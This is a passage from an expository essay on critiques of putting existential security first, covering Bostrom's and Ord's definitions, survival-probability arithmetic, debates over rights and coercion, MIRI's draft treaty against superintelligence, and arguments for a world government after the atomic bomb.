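# Critiques of existential security as an overriding civilizational goal

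## What existential security means

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of human extinction, or of any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. The idea comes mainly from philosophers who worked at Oxford in the early 21st century and studied the worst disasters humanity could face, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Some of them hold the security-first view, which is that reaching existential security should take priority over nearly all of a civilization's other aims. Most critics of this view also want safety, but they object to what a civilization might do to itself, its dissenters or its rivals to achieve it.

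### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom (2012) gave the usual definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*: a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's book for general readers, *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Because the harm must be permanent, a new dark age,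 however terrible, would not qualify if people eventually recovered from it.

Extinction is the plainest case. Another is unrecoverable collapse, in which civilization falls everywhere and never rises again. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for good. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. Ord's example is "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules the world and nobody can get free of it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a case that fits none of these neatly. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

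Bostrom lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, a broader set than Ord's. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. The third is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the value it could have had. For instance, machines that feel nothing might replace conscious beings. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong. Stagnation could take the form of a plateau if a stable global regime blocked further technology. Even a comfortable plateau is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's list, though it does not clearly count as a dystopia on Ord's.

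The concept depends partly on values, as Bostrom acknowledges. An observer could recognize extinction or stagnation from the facts alone, but has to make a value judgement to call a rich and capable future dismally flawed. Two people who agree to minimize existential risk may therefore disagree about which futures they are trying to avoid.

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and Greaves discusses further difficulties in defining which events count as one. Extinction itself cannot be the criterion, because the laws of thermodynamics guarantee it eventually; only premature extinction matters. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if successors with the same morally important traits carry on. The definition could instead cover any event about as bad as premature extinction, but that works only for people who think premature extinction is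 very bad, and some do not. Some views in population ethics give little weight to people who would never exist, and others give relieving suffering a much higher priority than creating happiness. People who hold such views may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as among the worst possible catastrophes.

Defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value also makes some catastrophes hard to recognise. If a regime seized the whole world and looked unshakeable, nobody alive at the time could be certain that the takeover was a catastrophe, since the regime might fall in fifty years. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, under which the takeover is a catastrophe if it sharply lowers the value one could reasonably expect of the future.

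### Security first, then reflection

Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that over the next few centuries people will either act decisively to protect their future or, in all likelihood, lose it. Existential security is his term for escaping this danger. *Existential security*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Ord in dividing the task into preserving humanity's potential, by dealing with the most pressing risks, and protecting it, by building lasting safeguards against later ones. Ord helped found the movement that the forum serves, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

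Security is only the first stage of Ord's strategy. The second is what he calls the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what they want to do with the future, and the third is the effort to achieve it. Ord told Fitch that the reflection could last for centuries. It would be a public conversation that anyone could join or ignore, on questions such as how to govern many planets or how free people should be to alter their own nature.

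The philosopher William MacAskill had sketched the same order of events in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He proposed first reducing the risk of extinction to practically zero, then building a society that keeps as many options open as possible while it studies what is of value. He imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and in another interview suggested a million years. He reasoned that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, so people today are probably making mistakes of similar depth, and it would be reckless to spread them across the galaxy before finding out. These spans of time are illustrations. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord did not intend an exact proposal, and argues that a few years might be enough with the help of advanced AI.

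The order matters for the dispute because it makes security a means of keeping choices open for people who will know more. A form of security that closed those choices would defeat its purpose. Bostrom makes a related point by comparing humanity to a rocket. A rocket is in a fairly sustainable state on the launch pad or coasting in space, but not in mid-air. There, it could burn just enough fuel to hover, which would keep it in place for longer, but then it would crash. The better policy is to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than try to settle into whatever state it could keep up for a while. On this view, the goal does not include halting technological change.

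### Why a small constant risk is not enough

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, and the centuries are independent. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. Even at 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of centuries grows.

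Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, calculate that if the risk stayed at that level each century, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84%. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year when discounting future costs. *Extinction risk and longtermism* shows that this rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving one century and a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years.

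A falling risk behaves differently. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … , and this product never drops below about 81%. Nearly all the danger lies in the first few centuries. Here is the chance of survival under several patterns of risk:

| Risk per century | After 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
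| One in six, constant | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | practically nil |
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the number of the century) | 74% | 59% | 47% |
| 10%, halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the fourth row, the risk falls every century, but so slowly that the chance of survival still sinks towards zero. That chance stays above zero only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total, as they do in the halving series, where 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on comes to 20%.

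A constant risk is compatible with existential security over any limited period if it is low enough. Ord mentions that humanity would have a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. A 90% chance of surviving that long at constant risk requires a risk of about one in 95,000 per century, which is less than a ten-thousandth of his estimate for this century. Because of this gap, writers on existential security discuss transforming institutions rather than managing particular hazards.

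The same arithmetic poses a problem for the security-first view if risk will stay high whatever anyone does. Surviving this century would then mostly expose humanity to similar risk in the next, and the great value of the long-term future would drop out of the calculation. The case for astronomical stakes therefore needs what Jebari and Adler call the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is unusually high now, will remain so for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. They note that its defenders have seldom given arguments for the predicted fall. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of the value of reducing risk mistakenly use cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period, and ignore the background risk that would remain.

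### Four claims that often travel together

Advocates and critics tend to confuse four claims about existential security: that it is good, that it outranks other aims, that it must be permanent, and that it must cover the whole world. Someone who rejects one of these claims need not reject the others.

Hardly anyone denies that security is good, apart from the doubters about extinction whom Greaves describes. Bostrom points out that utilitarians are not the only people who support it. People may feel loyalty to the shared human project, or a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and a believer may think that God would not want the creation destroyed. He adds that these outlooks can differ widely on how much priority to give to preventing catastrophe.

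The claim that existential security should take priority over other goals is much stronger. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, tests the rule on an invented case. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If the future without such a government is worth 100, barring extinction, then refusing the government gives an expected value of 99, and accepting it gives 95. Maxipok still favours the government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The paper's main argument against the rule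 is that futures do not come in only two kinds, excellent and nearly worthless. If they did, the rule would be safe. The paper accepts that the long-term future matters enormously and that reducing existential risk is important.

For anyone who cares about very long spans of time, the arithmetic implies that risk must stay low permanently. But a critic may support drastic measures against a particular danger for thirty years and still reject any arrangement that later generations could not undo. It also matters whether the low risk or the institutions are meant to be permanent. Risk could stay low forever under institutions that people keep replacing, and it is lock-in only if risk stays low because one set of institutions has made itself impossible to remove.

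How much of the world must be covered by security measures depends on the danger. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for everyone, while an agreement to give up a dangerous technology might fail if a single state defected. He adds that some future dangers might require every state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. He later developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Worldwide coverage need not mean a world state. Jebari and Adler consider systems of global governance ranging from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a central government with a monopoly on force.

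### Who holds the security-first view, and how strongly

The most emphatic statement is Bostrom's from 2003, quoted in *Existential risk*, that for standard utilitarians "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. That claim is addressed only to utilitarians, and by 2012 Bostrom was calling maxipok at best a rule of thumb for impersonal moral action, without absolute validity. In the same paper he warned that talk of speculative risks could be used to excuse aggression and oppressive security bureaucracies. Ord addresses humanity at large and calls safeguarding the future "the defining challenge of our time", though he conceded to Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach.

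According to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the Forethought paper, a popular view among longtermists is that improving the long-term future amounts to reducing existential risk. Longtermists hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. One reader replied to the summary that a rule of thumb can only be more or less useful, not false, and that critics should instead target the stronger claim that nearly everyone who acts for the impartial good should be guided by it. That distinction is fair. It also matters whether an individual or a state puts preventing catastrophe first, because a state can enforce that ranking with police and an army, while a donor who gives everything to the cause coerces nobody. Most of the objections concern states.

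Some critics of existential security deny that the interests of vast numbers of possible people can justify coercing actual people, and some fear a world sovereign more than the dangers it would guard against. Dynamists and accelerationists defend open-ended experiment and rapid invention, and a related argument holds that slowing technology down may raise total risk. Others worry that surveillance could hinder dissent and moral progress, or expect one power's search for absolute safety to provoke arms races and preventive war. Others dispute the estimates of risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that doubts about the leading arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Some critics doubt that governments ever give back emergency powers, and *Democratising Risk* warns of "response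 risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do more harm than good. Defenders reply to several of these objections that a permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so the goal of existential security, properly understood, already includes a reason to avoid one.

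## Do vast future stakes justify coercion?

The simplest case for putting existential security first is arithmetical. If the future could hold enough lives, even a minute cut in the risk of losing it seems to outweigh almost anything a government might do to people now. As a case for coercion, the argument runs:

1. The future could hold vast numbers of lives, and each matters as much as a life today.
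2. The right way to compare options is by expected value, which multiplies how good each possible result would be by its probability.
3. A tiny cut in existential risk is therefore worth more than very large costs to people alive now.
4. When this much is at stake, expected value outweighs rights, consent and democratic procedure.
5. Some coercive measures would cut existential risk.
6. Governments may therefore use those measures, and perhaps must.

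### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom supplied the best-known figures for the first half of this argument. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. A policy that lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) therefore has the same expected value as saving a hundred million (10^8) lives.

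This is his conservative estimate, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gives 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He writes that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His own inputs give a result ten billion times larger (10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives, where he has 10^20). Oddly, an error of ten orders of magnitude makes no difference to his conclusion, because the stakes are already so large.

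The result depends much more on how much risk remains after the present danger. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a blog series about inflated estimates, opens by quoting Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. That number assumes that humanity lasts the whole billion years. If the risk instead stays at 1% per century, humanity survives for about 100 more centuries on average, which at a billion lives per century comes to 10^11 lives. The same tiny cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

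Bostrom derives maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, from the size of the stakes. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so people following maximin would act as if extinction were certain, and Bostrom jokes that everyone ought to start partying. He defends maxipok by arguing that altruism is too scarce to waste on less effective projects. This argument leaves open whom a government may coerce and what it may force them to do.

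Maxipok also leaves out much of the harm that coercion might do. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action on expected value into two parts:

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Here P_x and P_b are the chances of avoiding catastrophe with and without the action, and K_x and K_b are the values of the future in each case if no catastrophe happens. For the world government that removes a 1% risk but makes the future 5% worse, the first part, which is the only part that matters under maxipok, is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

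The vast value of the future justifies coercion only with a further premise, the fourth in the list above. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, call the reasoning behind this premise the stakes-sensitivity argument. Many people think that in a war or a natural disaster, governments may override rights they must normally respect. The argument is that if protecting thousands of lives can justify this, protecting trillions must justify it too.

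### Would Rawls's contractors insist on democracy?

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons base their argument about political rights on John Rawls's theory of justice, not on a sum of future lives. Rawls, an American philosopher, asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. He held that people in this "original position" would guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, including an equal vote and equal access to public office.

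The parties must choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. Nobody would want principles that left later people dead or permanently oppressed, so the parties will care a great deal about existential risk. They also know the general facts of politics, which Porter and Gibbons think include three weaknesses of democracy. Voters have little reason to inform themselves or to correct their biases, since a single vote hardly ever changes anything, and politicians who want re-election favour quick and visible benefits. The parties therefore have grounds to doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk.

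The parties need not know which system would do better than an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons compare them to a man at the races who sees a horse hobbling with three legs in casts and has reason to doubt it before he looks at the others. The parties similarly have reason to drop the guarantee of an equal vote and let societies experiment. A society might give more power to better-informed citizens or choose its legislators by lot. It would still have to protect freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and political inequalities would have to benefit the people with less power.

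Porter and Gibbons say that existential risk gives the parties "significant", though not necessarily decisive, reason to reject democracy as a requirement of justice, and they set aside Rawls's argument that an equal vote supports people's self-respect. But their test requires an institution to always minimize existential risk, and it is doubtful that *any* institution does, including freedom of speech and freedom of movement. They accept in their conclusion that if other requirements of justice interfere with minimizing existential risk, the parties may have reason to give those up too.

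The experiments would also be hard to judge. As Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, nobody can wait for extinction to find out which system prevents it best, so a society would have to judge a system by how informed and far-sighted its decisions generally are. On that kind of evidence democracies do fairly well. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Porter and Gibbons reply that existing autocracies are the wrong comparison, since they have in mind liberal systems without equal votes. That is fair, but such systems are largely untried, so they have little record to compare with that of democracies. People without a vote would also find it hard to end an experiment that was going wrong.

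### A treaty against superintelligence

Existential risk already figures in a detailed plan for state control of a technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join later, under pressure from economic sanctions if necessary.

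The treaty sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training with more than 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10^24 would be illegal. That ceiling is lower than the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. People could go on using existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

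To enforce these limits, governments would track the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, using sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigations. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the banned level, so small unregistered clusters would be of limited use for evading the limits.

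The treaty would also ban some research, including work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but it would still allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the computing limits would not hold without the ban. Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three every year. After three years at that rate, work that once took 16 chips would take less than one, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers instead, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

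MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a council, initially of the United States and China, that would govern by unanimous consent. Member states could withdraw on 12 months' notice and, as a last resort, use force against facilities developing superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers its provisions as an illustration and says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

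Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They reply that superintelligence could itself leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison favours the treaty over an unrestrained race, but it does not show that the treaty is safer for liberty than milder regulation. They reject milder regulation for a different reason, which is that nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

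The treaty's proponents start from the view, which they say many experts hold, that there is around a 10% chance of future AI causing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that means 800 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Someone who rejects Bostrom's argument from 10^16 future lives may therefore still support the treaty, if the 10% estimate is reliable enough and the treaty would remove most of the danger.

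### Rights and their thresholds

Many people think it is wrong to do certain things to a person even when the total result would be better. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, called such limits side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, rights restrict what governments may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer rights violated. If side constraints are absolute, the argument for coercion fails at its fourth step, however many lives the future holds.

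Few philosophers treat rights as absolute. Barrett and Schmidt note that even Nozick thought preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override rights, although his footnote left the question open. Most defenders of rights would let the authorities quarantine a traveller to stop a plague. But once they accept that a right gives way when enough lives are at stake, the astronomical number of possible future lives could leave the right with little force. Suppose the threshold is a million lives. If a one-in-a-hundred-million cut in existential risk counts as saving a hundred million lives, the right gives way to almost any policy that affects the risk of extinction.

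A defender of rights can resist this argument by refusing to measure the threshold for coercion in expected lives. Quarantine prevents a probable harm to actual people, which a government cannot say of locking up a chemist for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving humanity. It is also unclear who is wronged if future people never exist. Barrett and Schmidt think that duties of justice to future people may not include a duty to bring them into existence, which would leave a lasting tension between justice and the priority of avoiding extinction. But everyone an extinction would kill does have a complaint, and a substantial chance of eight billion deaths is enough to justify drastic action.

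Rights also support some restrictions. Libertarians often let the state stop one person from threatening another's safety. A company that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone is threatening people who never agreed to the risk, so stopping it need not violate its rights. Someone who takes side constraints seriously could therefore accept a cap on the largest training runs, provided the 10% estimate is sound. The ban on research is harder to defend this way, because a researcher who publishes a more efficient algorithm endangers people only through what others later do with it. Porter and Gibbons's argument would permit taking the vote from citizens who have threatened nobody.

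Some philosophers think the stakes can affect whether a government's power is legitimate. Barrett and Schmidt discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that states may legitimately use otherwise illegitimate powers in a grave enough emergency, perhaps including climate change. They expect most theorists to disagree, because few people think a state can gain the right to rule by doing enough good, even though it can lose that right by acting very badly. They add that a permanent state of emergency should particularly worry longtermists because it risks abuse and totalitarian capture.

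### Tiny probabilities

Suppose one option saves a hundred lives for certain, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 1,000 lives, yet many people find choosing it absurd. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for giving up sure goods for tiny chances of enormous ones. Bostrom's example has the same structure, since the policy would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

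Some philosophers accept fanaticism, partly because the theories that avoid it also have strange implications. One such theory puts a ceiling on value, so a sufficiently small chance of even the best future cannot justify a given sacrifice. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. By common-sense standards, no better future could justify giving this one up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of the better future. But a low ceiling might strengthen maxipok, because almost any civilization that survived would come close to it, leaving extinction as the main thing to avoid. *Beyond Existential Risk* ultimately finds this defence inadequate.

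The fanaticism objection has less force against state policy. Barrett and Schmidt observe that institutions are much more likely than individuals to affect the long-term future. The MIRI treaty, for example, is a response to a supposed one-in-ten chance of extinction, and acting on a probability that high doesn't require fanaticism.

Coercion might also raise existential risk, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to justify it by tiny probabilities. It could drive dangerous work into hiding, provoke a war or help a tyrant to power. If a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing catastrophe is worth a hundred million lives, then the same chance of causing one is as bad as losing that many. Bostrom similarly suggests that if good works saved a billion lives, their indirect effect on existential risk, whether "positive or negative", would almost certainly matter more than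 the direct benefit. The astronomical argument therefore cannot favour a coercive measure until someone knows whether the measure raises or lowers the risk, and nobody can detect a change of one in a hundred million.

### Sacrificing the present

Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) contrasted utopian planning, which remakes a society to fit a distant ideal, with piecemeal reform, which deals with the most urgent evils one at a time. Popper thought that utopian planners would end up suppressing their critics, because the ideal is too far away for anyone to check whether the plan is working. In his lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Isaiah Berlin argued that people who believe in a final solution to humanity's problems will think any sacrifice justified, and that the sacrifices continue while the ideal never arrives.

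Peter Singer and Émile Torres both applied this kind of warning to existential risk in 2021. Singer, a utilitarian who supports work to prevent extinction, recalled in *The Hinge of History* that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He worried that present problems could seem almost insignificant compared with the survival of the species. Torres, a former longtermist, argued in *Against Longtermism* that the outlook could lead believers to excuse atrocities for the sake of a vast future.

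Popper's contrast leaves room for some work on existential security. A pandemic or a nuclear war is the sort of concrete evil he wanted governments to fight, and it is possible to check whether laboratories follow safety rules. His warning applies more strongly to Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, which treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as comparable to extinction. A government that coerced people to prevent such a failure would be pursuing a distant ideal in the way Popper feared.

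The comparison with Stalin shows that people have used the promise of an immense future benefit to excuse immense crimes, but it gives no reason to think that future lives are unimportant. Barrett and Schmidt point out that longtermism could be true and still be easy to abuse. Anyone deciding how much power to give a government has to consider both possibilities.

Leading longtermists have rejected the conclusion that vast future stakes justify coercion. Ord warned in *The Precipice* against feeling entitled to do whatever it takes. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations that seem to justify harmful acts by their consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. A rule against harm that rests only on the first reason may not hold when a calculation seems sound enough. The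 second reason, if correct, means that existential security does not outrank rights, at least below some very high threshold.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley criticize the astronomical argument from within longtermism. They want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes but think this argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would cut pensions, medical care and the arts for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilization. Most citizens would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley see clear moral objections to imposing it on them.

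They argue instead from the value people already place on their own safety. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

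They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, AI safety research and steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies put a money value on a "statistical life", based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year. The comparison looks like this:

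| | Cautious assumptions | Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and the cautious estimate of the benefit to them alone is still about $517 billion. The weakest number is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by calling it a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 points to break even, so they have some room for error but not much.

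They also argue that a strongly longtermist government would gain little extra safety by spending more. The best measures already pass the cost-benefit test, and each measure reduces the risk left for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point of risk. If a monitoring system had already halved the second, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

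Cost-benefit analysis misses measures that would help humanity recover but save few people now, such as refuges for survivors. Shulman and Thornley would have longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to pay for these. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. They say longtermists should not press governments, even in private, to do more than citizens are willing to pay for. They think people may reasonably fear that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" would impose burdens on the present, and that a binding commitment not to press for more would make cooperation possible.

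This is a good answer to the claim that taking catastrophe seriously requires extreme sacrifice, but it applies better to spending than to coercion, because most of the package consists of things governments can buy. Cost-benefit analysis could also favour much harsher measures if they cut the risk enough. On the same cautious assumptions, a treaty that lowered the risk of global catastrophe by one percentage point over a decade would be worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans alone. An analyst would have to weigh that against the lost benefits of AI and whatever researchers and other citizens would pay to keep the freedoms the treaty took away. Someone who believes in side constraints would object to pricing those freedoms at all.

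## The argument for a world sovereign

A member state could withdraw from MIRI's proposed treaty on 12 months' notice. Some thinkers hold that humanity's survival should not depend on agreements that governments can leave. They argue for a world sovereign, a single authority able to impose its decisions on every state and person in matters that could lead to catastrophe. Their argument began as an explanation of why people need governments.

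### From mutual fear to a common power

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked how people would live without a government. He argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with help from others. When two people want the same thing, each has reason to fear the other. Waiting to be attacked is dangerous, so it is sensible to overpower anyone who might become a threat before they can attack. Even people who would be content with what they have must then do the same to survive. Hobbes called this condition war even when nobody is fighting, and compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

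Hobbes argued that promises cannot end the war of all against all, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Alliances fail too, because a slightly larger group can defeat a small one, and a large one falls apart once it has beaten its common enemy. He concluded that everyone must hand over their power to one person or assembly strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

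Hobbes did not extend his argument for a sovereign to relations between states, although he saw that rulers face one another in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He reasoned that because rulers protect their subjects' industry, hostility between states does not cause the misery of life without government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) credits him with first arguing that a world state is unnecessary. It adds that he thought leagues of states were useful while they lasted.

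This exception depends on a state being able to keep most of its people alive and working while it stands ready to fight. Nuclear weapons put that in doubt. They also give states something like the equality that Hobbes saw among individuals, since a weak country with a few bombs can destroy the cities of a strong one.

### One world or none

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, formed a federation after the war to warn the public about them. In 1946 it published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others, which sold 100,000 copies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) explains that the scientists were convinced the bomb was no secret, because any technically advanced country could repeat their work. They were also convinced that no defence would ever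 be adequate against a weapon that let a single aircraft destroy a city. If they were right, a state could no longer protect its people by keeping its research secret or defending its borders.

In an essay quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, Einstein wrote that there was "only one way out", a supranational organization that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* describes "One World or None" as the leading conviction of scientists, journalists and politicians about the world the bomb had created.

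The Federation of American Scientists itself no longer agrees. Its 2007 introduction to *One World or None* calls the title "quaintly anachronistic" and denies that dealing with nuclear dangers requires a world government. It also notes that none of the essayists foresaw the Cold War, in which deterrence seems to have been more reliable than they expected. More than eighty years without a nuclear war are evidence against the prediction that the world must unite or be destroyed, though they are weaker evidence about the next thousand years.

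Governments did consider international control of the bomb. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), Campbell Craig describes a 1946 US State Department report proposing that an international agency inspect every country and gradually take over American atomic materials. President Truman would not risk it, because the Soviet Union might build a bomb in secret. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee against cheating was too weak. The plan the United States finally put to the United Nations let the Americans keep their bombs until inspections were fully in place, and denied the Soviet Union a veto over punishing violators. Stalin saw that the Americans would dominate the new agency, and the plan failed.

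Serious talk of world government had largely disappeared by the 1950s, but around 1960 the idea gained two unlikely supporters, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau. Both were leading American realists, meaning they saw international politics as a struggle for power among states with no authority above them. After the invention of hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, both concluded that a world state had become logically necessary. Morgenthau had warned in 1947 that such a state might be a "totalitarian monster", but he now wrote that the nuclear threat pointed to merging all national sovereignties into one state with a monopoly of the most destructive weapons.

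Craig's earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that neither man knew how to achieve world government while the superpowers were rivals, whereas the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for war on the Soviet Union to create one. Morgenthau thought the two sides would have to settle their contest for power before either would disarm. According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, Craig found that Morgenthau wavered between describing a world state and recommending one.

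### Would anything less than a world state solve the nuclear problem?

Craig, a scholar of international relations, argues that only a world sovereign would prevent nuclear war. Several states have thermonuclear weapons, and no authority can stop those states from using them. He expects a nuclear war sooner or later if this situation continues.

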